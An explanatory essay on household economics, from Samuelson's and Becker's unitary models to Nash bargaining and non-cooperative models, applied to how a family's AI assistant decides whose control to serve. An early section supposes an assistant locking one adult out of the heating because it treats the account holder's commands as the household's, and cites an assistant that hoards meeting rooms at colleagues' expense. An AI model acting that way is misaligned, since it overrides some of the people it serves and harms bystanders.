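# Unitary and Collective Models of the Household and Their Lessons for AI Assistants Serving Families

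## The question of whose control a family's AI assistant should increase

Household economics is the study of how people who live together decide what to buy, how much to work and how to share what they have. Its oldest formal approach, the unitary model, treats a household as one decision-maker with a single, stable ranking of outcomes. From around 1980, economists built alternatives in which each spouse has separate preferences and one may have more influence than the other. Designers of AI assistants for families face the same choice between models, because an assistant that serves "the household" needs some account of what the household wants and who can speak on its behalf.

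Ines and Paul, an invented couple, have a seven-year-old daughter, Lotte. One AI assistant runs their heating, keeps the calendar, does the shopping and pays the bills. Ines registered it, so the account is hers. Its designer gave it a single instruction, to increase the household's control over its own life. Much of the time this works well. When the assistant books the boiler service before winter and pays the electricity bill on time, everyone in the house benefits.

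The parts of such an assistant already exist. Amazon says Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its voice assistant, can adjust thermostats, update family calendars and fill grocery carts from a week's menu. Rowan, an assistant inside the budgeting app Rocket Money, can negotiate recurring charges and set up automated transfers, according to EMARKETER's *Rocket Money launches an Anthropic-powered virtual assistant*. Google's CC began as a personal daily briefing. In September 2026, Google turned it into a shared agent for up to six people, with its own Google account, according to *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026).

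AI assistants already play a part in family disagreements. *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025) describes how Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, used Alexa+ to settle a recurring argument at home about where to eat. He asked it which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested, and the family went for sushi. This gave her slightly more influence over the decision, because her father asked for her suggestions and not a sibling's.

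### One thermostat, two adults

On a January evening, the thermostat in Ines and Paul's house is set to 18°C. Ines likes it there, partly because she watches the gas bill. Paul works from home and wants 21°C. The assistant could try to increase the household's control in several ways.

The assistant could follow the most recent request, so that Ines and Paul could each choose any temperature until the other changed it. It could treat Ines's schedule as the household's and return to 18°C whenever Paul turned the dial, so that his changes lasted no more than a few minutes. Or it could refuse any change that both adults had not approved. That rule would let Ines keep the evening at 18°C, where the thermostat is already set, even though it seems to treat both adults equally.

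Under all three arrangements, "the household" can achieve any temperature the boiler can produce, because either one adult can order it or the two can order it together. All three therefore satisfy the designer's instruction equally well, even though what Paul can achieve alone ranges from every temperature to none, a difference he would quickly notice. The outcome can be worse if the software treats commands from Ines's account as the household's commands, because it then counts Paul's use of the dial as a disturbance and locking him out as an improvement, even if nobody intended that.

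Disagreements of this kind are ordinary. In *Thermostat wars*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) followed 112 adults in Columbus, Ohio, for two weeks and asked them every night whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and whether anyone at home had talked about how warm or cool it was. The researchers sorted the conversations in the 1,568 diary observations into agreements, compromises and conflicts. Occupants agreed from start to finish in an agreement, moved from disagreement to agreement in a compromise, and never agreed in a conflict. Women were marginally more likely to report conflicts, and men were more likely to report agreements and compromises. Someone was more likely to adjust the thermostat on days with an agreement or a compromise, although the researchers had predicted fewer adjustments after agreements.

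The gender difference is hard to interpret. Each household had only one diarist because attempts to recruit pairs had failed, so the data cannot show whether men and women had different conversations or described similar ones differently. One spouse may well report a compromise where the other reports a conflict. Sintov and colleagues also note that a meter gives one figure for the whole home, yet researchers in their field often treat that figure as if it reflected the preferences of whichever occupant answered the survey. An assistant that learned "the household's" favourite temperature from the thermostat's log would make the same mistake.

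### Utility, efficiency and shared goods

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Paul's function gives 21°C a higher number than 18°C, and Ines's does the reverse.

Ines and Paul can have separate utility functions and still care about each other. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) gives a common version in which each partner's utility is their own satisfaction plus some fraction of the other's. A fraction of zero describes an egoist, and a fraction between zero and one describes someone who cares about their partner, but less than about themselves. Suppose Ines and Paul each lose satisfaction with the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, and each counts the other's satisfaction at half weight. Paul's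 preferred setting then falls from 21°C to 20°C, and Ines's rises from 18°C to 19°C, so the gap between them shrinks from 3°C to 1°C. The textbook describes love in general as having a similar effect, in that it removes the most unequal outcomes but usually leaves some disagreement.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no member can be made better off without making another worse off. If temperature is the only thing at stake, 16°C fails this test in Ines and Paul's house because both would rather have 19°C, and 23°C fails too. Every setting from 19°C to 20°C passes, since any move within that range makes one of them better off and the other worse off. (Without their affection for each other, the efficient range would be 18°C to 21°C.) An assistant that aimed only at Pareto efficiency would avoid the obviously bad settings but have no basis for choosing among the efficient ones, which are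 the ones the couple disagree about.

The thermostat causes more trouble than lunch because heating is a public good within the household, which means that members consume it jointly and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. An apple is a private good, because if Paul eats it, Ines cannot. Some goods are both, such as a car that takes one parent to work on Monday and the whole family to the coast on Saturday. An assistant can often give each person the private goods they want, such as different sandwiches or alarms, but everyone has to share one level of heating.

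Browning and colleagues add that whether a good is public or private is independent of who controls it, which matters a good deal for assistants. Parents control much of what a small child privately consumes, and one person can hold the password for heating that everyone in the house feels.

Spending on children is the other standard example of a household public good. Lotte's swimming lessons benefit both parents, whoever pays, because both care how she does. In Browning and colleagues' formulation, each parent's utility includes the child's utility, with a weight that can differ between the parents. Both parents can therefore value the lessons and still disagree about whether to spend the next fifty euros on swimming or the gas bill.

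Lotte appears in that formulation only through her parents' concern for her. The alternative is to treat the child as another decision-maker, which turns a couple with one child into a three-person household. The textbook calls the choice "a very difficult question" and suggests that the answer may depend on age, education, occupation and income. The designer of the family's assistant will have made this choice, deliberately or by default, by the time Lotte first asks it to turn up the heating.

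### Principals and two senses of empowerment

AI developers use the word "principal" for a person or group that an assistant works for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. If Claude translates for someone, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other person in the conversation is not. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

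In the January evening example, Paul's request for 21°C is an instruction if he is a principal. If he is a third party, it is only information about his comfort, which deserves consideration, but the assistant may still leave the heating at 18°C. Making the whole family the principal does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as an instruction from the family.

The designer's word "control" is just as ambiguous. Development economists and AI researchers both use the word "empowerment", but they mean different things by it. In *Women's Power in the Household*, a review of research on couples in low- and middle-income countries, Jayachandran and Voena (2025) avoid the word for their main concept. They note that people often use it for women's overall status in society, and that it can mean either the power a person has now or the process of gaining power. They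 study household power, which they define as a person's degree of influence over the household's choices. On this definition, power within a household is finite, so if Ines gains influence over the heating, Paul loses some.

In AI research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine its future states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of which has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves the room.

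Suppose Ines has agreed to leave all heating decisions to Paul, and then the boiler fails. Paul still has all the household power over the temperature, but nothing he decides can change it, so he has no empowerment in the AI sense. Repairing the boiler restores his control without changing how the couple divide power. Empowerment in this sense is therefore not in fixed supply, and an assistant can sometimes raise it for everyone at once.

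An assistant can also increase one person's control while reducing another's. Yang and colleagues use the term "bystanders" for people whom an assistant's actions affect but whom it does not serve. One of their examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work. The assistant can do this without aiming to harm the colleagues or even having information about them. An assistant that booked the family car for Ines every Saturday morning could reduce Paul's control in the same way.

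### Describing a household and designing for one

Economists can find out whether households behave like one person by looking at what families do with their money and time. But spending data alone cannot settle whether an assistant should treat a family as one person, because that is a normative question.

If Paul defers to Ines on everything, the family's choices will look like those of a single consistent person, because they are Ines's choices. Jayachandran and Voena explain that the unitary model fits a family run by a benevolent dictator, an idea they trace to Gary Becker in 1974, but that it leaves unstated who holds the power and where it comes from. An assistant that learned from such a family's behaviour would find a coherent "household preference" and could serve it for years, but that coherence would not be evidence that Paul is content with the arrangement.

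The inference also fails in the other direction. Ines and Paul might disagree about nearly everything and, for that reason, want one assistant with one set of house rules. Their disagreements count against describing them as a single person, but not against the arrangement, provided both really agreed to it.

The facts about households still matter to the design because they affect how much is at stake. If all the members of a family wanted the same things, it would hardly matter whose commands the assistant obeyed. It matters more if they want different things and if control over a resource changes what the family does with it. But applying evidence about money to assistants requires assuming that control over an assistant works inside a family roughly as control over income does. There are reasons to doubt this, since spending money leaves less of it, while giving a spoken command doesn't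 use anything up, and anyone in the room can give one unless the settings prevent it.

Some AI researchers have begun to address the normative question of how to add up control across people. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) observe that the established empowerment measure does not account for aggregation across several humans, and they propose an objective that does, using a different measure of each person's power. Their total depends only on the power of individuals, so the household is not counted separately, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total. They chose these properties because they worry mainly that humans will lose power. A designer with other worries could add up power differently, and measuring how much control Ines and Paul each have would not show that choice to be mistaken.

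Economics is a useful precedent because economists made the designer's simplification first, treating a household as if it had a single set of preferences, and worked with it for decades. *Engel curves of noncooperative households* describes this unitary model as standard practice before the 1990s. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, credit the model with being tractable, simple to test and easy to estimate, and treat its accuracy as a separate matter. They also object in principle that "Individuals, not groups, have preferences", so a household's preferences should be derived from those of its members and some process for reaching decisions. Another merit of the assumption was that evidence could show it to be wrong. For instance, it implies that a cash grant has the same effect whichever spouse receives it, which economists call income pooling.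 Researchers could check this against how families behaved, in later years by randomly assigning grants to women or men.

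## 1956 to 1979: the household as one decision-maker

Income pooling follows from the way the unitary model sets up a household's choice. Take a household with n members. Each member i brings in income yᵢ and consumes an amount xᵢ of private goods, and everyone shares an amount Q of a public good such as heating. Jayachandran and Voena write the household's problem as

maximise U(x₁, …, xₙ, Q) subject to p(x₁ + … + xₙ) + qQ ≤ Y

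where p is the price of private goods, q is the price of the public good and Y is the sum of the members' incomes. U, the household's single utility function, ranks every way of spending the money, including every way of dividing the private goods among the members. The constraint means only that the household cannot spend more than its members bring in together.

### Why it should not matter who receives the money

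U ranks only what the household consumes, so the members' separate incomes do not appear in it. They enter the budget only as part of the total, Y. If Ines's income falls by €500 and Paul's rises by €500, the household's ranking and budget are unchanged, so it makes the same choice. The amount of heating it chooses is therefore a function Q*(p, q, Y), and each member's private consumption likewise depends only on p, q and Y.

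An extra euro must also have the same effect whoever receives it. By the chain rule, ∂Q*/∂y₁ = ∂Q*/∂Y × ∂Y/∂y₁, and the last factor equals 1 for every member. Suppose the household's utility function is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + 2 ln Q, so Ines and Paul spend half their budget on shared goods and a quarter on each adult. A €400 grant then adds €200 to shared spending and €100 to spending on each adult, whether it goes to Ines's account or Paul's.

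Chiappori and Donni (2009), in *Non-unitary Models of Household Behavior*, state the prediction for exogenous income, money whose amount does not depend on the members' choices. Wages are different because an hourly wage is also the price of an hour of free time. If Paul's hourly pay rises, he may decide to work longer even in a unitary household, and the family may then eat out more. The model would therefore be contradicted if his grant and hers had different effects, but not if their pay rises did.

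### A second prediction, about prices

The unitary model also restricts how a household responds to prices. When food becomes more expensive, a household may change how much heating it buys partly because the relative prices have changed and partly because it is now poorer. A formula named after the economist Eugen Slutsky removes the effect of being poorer, by imagining that the household receives just enough money to afford its old purchases. If heating is good 1 and food is good 2, the compensated response of heating to the price of food is

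s₁₂ = ∂g₁/∂p₂ + g₂ × ∂g₁/∂Y

where g₁ and g₂ are the quantities of heating and food that the household buys, p₂ is the price of food and Y is the household's total budget. The term ∂g₁/∂p₂ is the change in heating purchases, per unit rise in the price of food, if nobody compensates the household. The rest of the formula adds the effect of the compensation. A household that buys g₂ units of food needs g₂ additional euros for each euro on the price, and ∂g₁/∂Y is the additional heating it buys with each of them.

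Slutsky symmetry (s₁₂ = s₂₁) is the prediction that the compensated effect of the price of food on heating purchases equals the compensated effect of the price of heating on food purchases. For example, a household with €3,000 that always spends a tenth of its budget on heating and a fifth on food buys 300 units of heating and 600 of food when each is €1 a unit. If food goes up by one cent, the household needs €6 in compensation and spends a tenth of that on heating, which buys 0.6 units. If heating goes up by one cent instead, the household needs €3 in compensation and spends a fifth of that on food, which also buys 0.6 units.

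The equality is a demanding test because common sense gives no reason to expect those two numbers to match. They match because one stable utility function governs both choices. If higher food prices gave Ines more influence over the budget, the couple's purchases could violate the equality. *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (Pollak 2002) explains that a household's demands look like those of a single consumer more or less exactly when they satisfy symmetry and a companion condition on the same set of responses. The companion condition implies, among other things, that a compensated rise in a good's price never leads the household to buy more of it.

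A household can satisfy Slutsky symmetry and still fail income pooling. This would happen if Ines and Paul gave more weight to the wishes of whoever brought in more money, but kept those weights the same when prices changed. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004), in *Collective and unitary models*, would still call that household unitary, because for any given split of income it has an ordinary utility function. They acknowledge that many economists would not. In the more common usage, which Jayachandran and Voena follow, a household must satisfy income pooling to count as unitary.

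### Samuelson's family consensus

All of this assumes that a household has a utility function. Samuelson (1956) gave one of the two classic justifications in *Social Indifference Curves*, though his main subject was whether economists could treat a whole country's demand as if it came from one person. He proved that in general they could not, then worried that he had proved too much, since the same argument applied to families. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, quotes his question: "Who after all is the consumer in the theory of consumer's (not consumers') behavior?" The theory described an individual, but families did the spending in most of the societies economists studied.

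Samuelson preferred to assume that family members keep their own preferences but agree by consensus on a joint welfare function W(U₁, …, Uₙ). W rises with each member's utility and reflects how deserving the family considers each person's consumption. If the family divides its money to maximise W, its total purchases look like those of a single consumer. An alternative was to assume that every family has a head whose preferences prevail, but Samuelson thought this unlikely in modern Western culture.

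The weights that W gives to the members must stay the same when prices and incomes change, but the amounts of money they receive generally have to change. Suppose Ines cannot eat gluten and the price of gluten-free bread doubles. A family with a stable consensus might well give her a larger share of its income, while one that split its income equally every month would not. Samuelson pointed out that a fixed split of this kind generally conflicts with maximising any welfare function, so even a couple with a fixed rule that looks fair can fail to behave like one consumer.

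Stable weights are a strong assumption for another reason. If Ines starts to earn more than Paul, she may expect more say, and the couple's old agreement may not survive. Chiappori and Donni note that Samuelson's result rules out bargaining, unless wages and individual incomes have no effect on each member's bargaining position. (Economists now describe the unitary model as the special case of the collective model in which the weights are fixed.)

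Samuelson was not confident that families reach a consensus. He called it "perhaps less unrealistic" than a ruling head, but added, in a passage reprinted by Jayachandran and Voena, "Perhaps Arrow will produce a proof that such a consensus is impossible." Kenneth Arrow had shown a few years earlier that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a few reasonable-looking conditions. Samuelson had identified what it would take for a family to act as one consumer, but offered no evidence that real families do so.

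### Becker's altruistic head

Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) without assuming a consensus. He assumed only that one member of the family cares enough about the others to give money to all of them. He called this person the head of the family, regardless of sex or age. The other members can be entirely selfish.

Suppose a parent has an income of 90, a child has 10, and the parent wants them to consume equal amounts. The parent gives the child 40, so each ends up with 50. If the parent's income were 70 and the child's 30, the parent would give 20, and each would again have 50. As long as the parent keeps giving, the gift changes to fully offset any shift in income between them. The parent in effect chooses how to divide the total of 100, and income pooling holds.

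The arrangement also works as insurance. If the child loses the whole 10, the total falls to 90 and the parent raises the gift to 45, so the child bears only half the loss. But all this depends on the parent giving money to the child. If the parent's income is 40 and the child's is 60, equal consumption would require the parent to take 10 from the child. If the parent can only give, the gift is zero, each consumes their own income, and it matters again who receives the money.

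In Becker's account, the family's utility function is the head's. He denied that this makes the head a dictator, arguing that the head gives voluntarily and would choose the same division even if he had the power to impose another. Pollak, however, argued that the head gets the outcome he likes best partly because Becker's assumptions prevent the other members from bargaining or making threats. Pollak also noted that when Becker applied the model to marriage, he cast the husband as the altruistic parent and the wife as the selfish child.

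### The Rotten Kid theorem

Becker went further and argued that a selfish child will act in the interests of the whole family, a result called the Rotten Kid theorem. Suppose the child can gain 5 by doing something that costs the parent 20. The child's income would rise to 15 and the parent's would fall to 70, for a total of 85. The parent would then equalise as before, leaving each of them with 42.5. The child would otherwise have had 50, and so declines out of self-interest.

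The same reasoning leads the child to make sacrifices. An act that cost the child 5 and gave the parent 20 would raise the total to 115 and leave each with 57.5. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) describes this as a two-stage game. Family members first choose actions that determine everyone's income, and then the head sees the result and distributes money. If the head gives each child more whenever the family has more, every child does best by making total family income as large as possible.

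Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, objected that this conclusion requires transferable utility. Roughly, this means that members can pass satisfaction to one another at a fixed rate by passing money. For the theorem to hold in general, each child's utility must take the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

where xᵢ is the child's spending, a stands for the actions of everyone in the family, A is the same for all the children and Bᵢ can differ from child to child. The children's actions may make money more or less enjoyable, but only for all of them together. If one child could make money more valuable to herself than to her brother, she could tilt the parent's gifts in her favour, even by doing something that reduced the family's income.

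The theorem can fail between spouses, as a case about a bedside light shows. A husband who controls the family's money likes to read in bed, and the light keeps his wife awake. He loves her, gives her a generous share of the money and turns the light off earlier than he otherwise would, but not as early as she would like. In the version in Bergstrom's survey, an electrician offers the wife a way to disable the light permanently without her husband ever finding out why. By Becker's reasoning, she should refuse even if she is entirely selfish. Losing the light would make her husband worse off, much as a loss of income would, and he would give her so much less that she would end up worse off too.

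With some preferences, however, she gains by accepting. Suppose the couple have €100 to divide, and the light makes each euro the husband spends on himself, mostly on novels, worth 1.5 times as much to him. He divides the money to maximise the square root of his own satisfaction plus the square root of hers. With the light, he keeps €60 and gives her €40. Without it, he splits the money equally, so she gets €50 and sleeps better. Leaving her sleep aside, the sum he maximises falls from about 15.8 to 14.1. She gains at his expense because, without the light, he gets less satisfaction from spending on himself and so gives her more of the money.

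The theorem can also fail when children choose how much to save, since a child who expects help later has less reason to save. Shelly Lundberg and Pollak found that it can also fail for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move house or have a child. According to Pollak, Becker later accepted that the critics had a point and listed his main assumptions. Everything that matters must be something people can buy and sell, which excludes leisure. There must be only one period, parents must give to their children, and parents must choose after the children do. Pollak thought these assumptions so restrictive that he doubted the theorem's relevance. Some later work has relaxed the conditions a little. In *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015), for instance, children can manipulate the parent to some extent, but the theorem still holds if the parent also treats the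 children's utilities as substitutes for one another.

### Agreement or one decider

Samuelson and Becker described very different families that could make exactly the same purchases. Whether Ines and Paul agree on every large purchase or Ines defers to Paul, their spending satisfies income pooling and Slutsky symmetry, as long as the agreement or Paul's preferences are stable. Bergstrom writes in his survey that data on a family's total consumption cannot distinguish a family that maximises a joint welfare function from a single rational consumer who spends the entire budget on himself.

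Household totals can also hide a very unequal division. If the couple spend €1,500 a month on private goods and have similar tastes, the receipts may look much the same whether each gets €750 or Paul gets €1,300 and Ines €200.

A household can pass the tests even if its members don't agree and no one person decides. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that moving money between people leaves their total purchases unchanged if they would all spend an additional euro in the same way. Suppose Ines and Paul would each spend half of any additional euro on food and half on books. If €100 moves from Paul to Ines, she buys €50 more of each and he buys €50 less of each. They may disagree about who should have the money, but the household's accounts would not show it.

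The tests are therefore more informative when a household fails them. If a grant to Ines and an equal grant to Paul have different effects on what the family buys, the family isn't choosing by one fixed ranking. The same effect from both grants could reflect consensus, Paul's authority or a coincidence of tastes. Browning and colleagues make a related point about welfare in their textbook: economists can recover an individual's preferences from that person's demands, but from a unitary household's demands they can usually recover only the household's utility function, not those of its members. They could estimate how much a higher gas price harms "the household" without learning whether Ines or Paul bears the cost.

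### Why economists kept the model

Economists had practical reasons to accept these limits. Household budget surveys recorded a family's total spending but not who consumed what, and *Individual Level Inequality* (2026) observes that the early models mirrored this structure. A theory with a utility function for each member would have required data that most researchers lacked. According to Pollak, economists before Becker simply treated families as individuals and didn't ask too many questions.

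The model also made precise predictions about demand from one assumption, that a household acts as a single decision-maker. If demand matched those predictions, researchers could work out the household's preferences and estimate how a tax or subsidy would affect its welfare. Chiappori and Donni think this largely explains the model's success over several decades, although later studies often rejected its predictions.

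The same surveys made income pooling harder to test. *Individual Level Inequality* notes that many social surveys record each person's earnings but combine most other income into a household total. Grants and benefits would give a cleaner test than earnings, but a household total does not show who received them.

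## 1980 to 1993: spouses who bargain

Samuelson and Becker said little about what either spouse could do if the couple failed to agree. *Marriage and household decision-making* (Manser and Brown, 1980) and *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions* (McElroy and Horney, 1981) made that question central by modeling the household's choices as a bargain between husband and wife, each with a separate utility function. Each spouse has a threat point, the payoff that spouse gets if they don't agree, which both papers took to be the payoff from divorce.

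### Dividing the gains from marriage

To predict where the bargain ends up, they used a rule that the mathematician John Nash had proposed around 1950. In the general form that Jayachandran and Voena give, the couple

maximise (u₁ − V₁)ᵅ × (u₂ − V₂)ᵝ subject to p(x₁ + x₂) + qQ ≤ Y

where u₁ and u₂ are the spouses' utilities within the marriage and V₁ and V₂ are their threat points. Each bracket is therefore one spouse's gain from reaching an agreement. The exponents α and β stand for bargaining skill, and the early papers set them equal.

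Suppose Ines and Paul together produce 100 units of well-being, which they can transfer between them one for one. If they divorced, Ines would have 20 and Paul 40, so they gain 40 in total by staying together. If Ines gets u, Paul gets 100 − u, and the rule maximises the product of their gains, (u − 20)(60 − u). The product is largest when u is 40, halfway between 20 and 60. Ines then gets 40 and Paul gets 60, each 20 more than after a divorce.

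Now suppose a new benefit for single parents raises Ines's threat point to 30. The couple maximise (u − 30)(60 − u), and the split becomes 45 and 55. They still have 100 to divide, and Ines never claims the benefit because she never leaves. Her share rises by only half as much as her threat point because the gain from staying together has shrunk from 40 to 30.

With unequal exponents, the spouses divide the gain in proportion to their skill. If α were three times β in the original example, Ines would get 30 of the 40 units of gain, and each spouse would end up with 50. Jayachandran and Voena point out that an intervention could then change the outcome without changing either spouse's alternatives to marriage. They also warn that calling this "skill" overlooks social norms that may discourage women from negotiating.

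Nash derived the product from a list of conditions, which Browning and colleagues set out in their textbook. Neither spouse accepts less than their threat point, and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Changing the scale on which someone's utility is measured does not change the bargain. If the spouses swap utilities and threat points, they swap outcomes too, a condition that fails when α and β differ. The last condition, independence, is that removing options the couple would not have chosen leaves the bargain unchanged.

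Nash's independence assumption can be disputed. Suppose no arrangement could give Ines more than 50. Under Nash's rule she still gets 40. Under an alternative by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, the spouses' gains are proportional to the most each could hope to gain, now 30 for Ines and 40 for Paul, so she ends up with about 37 and he with about 63. *Family Bargaining with Altruism* (Pollak, 2022) reports that Manser and Brown tried both rules.

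### What the threat of divorce implies

If the threat points never changed, the product of the two gains would be an ordinary household utility function, and the couple would fit the unitary model. But how well each spouse would live after divorce generally depends on prices and on that spouse's own income. When these change, so does the function the couple maximise, and both income pooling and Slutsky symmetry can fail.

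In the bargaining model, conditions outside the household can also affect a couple's choices. McElroy (1990), in *The Empirical Content of Nash-Bargained Household Behavior*, studied conditions that do so only by shifting the spouses' threat points, such as divorce settlements and the chances of remarriage. The textbook adds the guaranteed employment programmes in some Indian states, because Ravi Kanbur and Lawrence Haddad argued that these mainly improved wives' opportunities outside marriage. The model predicts that a change that only improves a wife's alternatives will improve her position within the marriage.

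However, when spouses bargain under the threat of divorce, it does not always matter who receives the money. Suppose the government has been paying Paul a child allowance of €200 a month and starts paying it to Ines instead. If they divorced, Lotte would live with Ines, who would receive the allowance under either policy. The change affects neither spouse's threat point nor the household's total income, so the couple strike the same bargain as before. They pass the income pooling test for this payment even though their interests are opposed.

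Divorce is also an implausible threat in many disagreements. Browning and colleagues remark that a couple is unlikely to invoke it when choosing who will walk the dog. Game theorists, including Ken Binmore, have gone further with models in which two people take turns making offers and either can leave for good. In these models, a threat to leave is empty if the person making it would do better by staying.

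Suppose Ines and Paul are equally patient, and each gets 10 for as long as an argument stays unresolved. They would split the 100 equally, because 50 is more than either would get from divorce. Raising Ines's divorce payoff from 20 to 30 would change nothing. If it rose to 55, Paul would have to give her 55, but no more. The shift from 40 to 45 in the earlier example therefore depends on treating divorce as the threat point, rather than as an option that matters only when someone would take it.

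### Separate spheres

In Lundberg and Pollak's (1993) *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, the threat is an uncooperative marriage rather than divorce. If spouses fail to agree, they stay married, but each supplies only the shared goods that custom assigns to their gender. Suppose custom makes Ines responsible for Lotte's clothes and lessons, and Paul for the house. Without an agreement, each would pay for their own sphere out of their own money and ignore the benefit to the other. Both would do better by cooperating, but the terms they agree on depend partly on what each would get in the uncooperative marriage.

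It can now matter who receives the child allowance. If the government paid Ines instead of Paul, she would have €200 more in the uncooperative marriage and he would have €200 less. Say this raises her threat point from 20 to 28 and lowers his from 40 to 36. He loses less than she gains because he also benefits from what she spends on Lotte. The bargain moves from 40 and 60 to 46 and 54, even if neither would consider divorce. Jayachandran and Voena think the model is particularly relevant to the many low- and middle-income countries where couples rarely separate.

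Lundberg and Pollak claimed only that the recipient "can--but need not" matter. One reason it might not is that Paul might give Ines money even in an uncooperative marriage, because he cares about Lotte, and Ines buys things for her. If he would have given €300 a month, he can cut this to €100 when the allowance goes to Ines, leaving both threat points unchanged. As in Becker's model, he can offset the allowance this way only until his gift reaches zero.

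Divorce law also matters. In *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, a book-chapter version of the paper, Lundberg and Pollak consider couples in which one spouse would prefer divorce to an uncooperative marriage and the other would not. The relevant threat is divorce if either spouse can divorce alone, but an uncooperative marriage if both must consent. The same change in the allowance could therefore affect such a couple in one country and not in another.

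The effect may also fade as new couples marry. If couples could sign binding agreements before marrying, husbands would promise their wives exactly €200 a month less, and only women who were already married would benefit from the policy. Pollak notes that American courts do not enforce such agreements. Without them, paying mothers makes marriage more attractive to women and less attractive to men. In a simple version of the model, the number of marriages rises if too few women had been willing to marry, and falls if too few men had been.

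### Spouses who don't cooperate

Other models drop the bargain altogether. Each spouse decides how much of their own income to put towards shared goods, taking the other's contribution as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would want to change their contribution given what the other is doing. (Despite the name, this is a different idea from Nash's bargaining rule.)

Browning and colleagues give an example in which each person's utility is their private spending multiplied by the household's shared spending. Suppose Ines and Paul each have €600. In equilibrium, each contributes €200 and keeps €400, so shared spending is €400 and each has a utility of 400 × 400 = 160,000. If each contributed €300 instead, each would have a utility of 300 × 600 = 180,000. But neither would stick to this without an agreement, because if Paul contributed €300, Ines would do best by cutting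 her contribution to €150.

The couple spend too little on shared goods because each ignores the other's benefit. Another euro of heating costs Ines a euro and warms them both, but she counts only her own warmth. In equilibrium, each would pay €1 for another euro of shared spending, so together they value it at €2. They would both gain from raising shared spending until the combined value of another euro fell to €1.

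If €100 now moves from Paul to Ines, she has €700 and he has €500. She raises her contribution to €300, and he lowers his to €100. Shared spending is still €400, and each still keeps €400. The household pools its income, even though the two have separate preferences, decide separately and do worse than they could.

With these preferences, a spouse who contributes to shared spending does best by spending the same amount privately as the household spends on shared goods. If both contribute, Ines's private spending, Paul's private spending and shared spending are therefore equal. Together they add up to the total income of €1,200, so each is €400, whoever earned the money. Economists call this local income pooling because it holds only while both contribute. If Ines had €900 and Paul €300, he would contribute nothing, she would contribute €450, and shared spending would rise from €400 to €450.

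Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2005), in *Distributional effects in household models*, extended the result to several shared goods. They found that, in general, both partners help pay for at most one good. To share the cost of two, they would have to agree exactly on the relative value of the two goods, which would happen only by coincidence. Each partner therefore ends up with their own sphere, as in Lundberg and Pollak's model, but these spheres come from preferences and incomes rather than custom.

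Their numerical example has two shared goods, which could be things for Lotte and things for the house. The woman cares relatively more about the first and the man about the second. With a household income of €3,000 a month, it works out as follows:

| Ines's income | Who pays for Lotte's things | Who pays for the house | Effect of moving a little more income from Paul to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
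| Below €375 | Paul | Paul | Spending on both falls |
| €375 to €1,000 | Both | Paul | None |
| €1,000 to €1,500 | Ines | Paul | Spending on Lotte rises, spending on the house falls |
| €1,500 to €2,000 | Ines | Both | None |
| Above €2,000 | Ines | Ines | Spending on both rises |

The first row is the most surprising. If Ines has no income, Paul spends about €714 on Lotte. If €375 of his income goes to Ines instead, she spends it all on herself, he cuts back, and spending on Lotte falls to €625, even though Ines cares relatively more about spending on Lotte than he does. A policy of paying mothers could thus reduce spending on children in some families.

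### When a payment has the same effect either way

Voluntary contributions can therefore explain income pooling, as can consensus, one spouse's authority or similar tastes. Ines and Paul might simply both be paying towards the heating. Pooling doesn't prove that a household is unitary, or even that the couple cooperate.

Couples who do cooperate can also pool income locally. If the threat is an uncooperative marriage in which both would pay towards the same good, a small transfer between them doesn't change that marriage, so it doesn't change the threat points or the bargain either. Browning and colleagues add that a sample may mix families that pool income with families that don't, so an average effect close to zero need not describe every household. They regard the amount of pooling as an empirical question and do not conclude that targeting payments is useless.

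The opposite finding, that a change in divorce law alters what married couples buy, is also ambiguous. It is consistent with bargaining, but Chiappori and Naidoo point out in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that spouses who never bargain may also respond. Someone who expects a larger share of the savings after a possible divorce is in effect richer today, and may spend accordingly. Researchers need more detailed predictions to tell the models apart. In a non-cooperative household, for example, the division of income matters only when the spouses pay for entirely separate sets of shared goods.

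### Where influence comes from, and how to observe it

Bargaining models are attractive because they explain influence, which Samuelson's model of a fixed consensus leaves unexplained. Ines has more say when her alternatives improve, and a researcher can list laws, benefits and job opportunities that would improve them. McElroy and Horney (1990) defended their approach on these grounds in *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions*, with examples ranging from alimony law to the distribution of food within poor families.

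They were replying to Pierre-André Chiappori, who had called the Nash model "neither convenient nor really restrictive". His objection has force because an economist who can choose the threat points freely can make the model fit any efficient outcome. Suppose Ines ends up with 40 and Paul with 60. Threat points of 20 and 40 would explain this if the two were equally skilled at bargaining, but so would 0 and 20. Threat points of zero for both would also explain it if Paul were one and a half times as skilled. The model makes a testable prediction only when the economist has a separate reason to believe in particular threat points. *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions* (Chiappori, 1991) considered the possibility of observing them independently.

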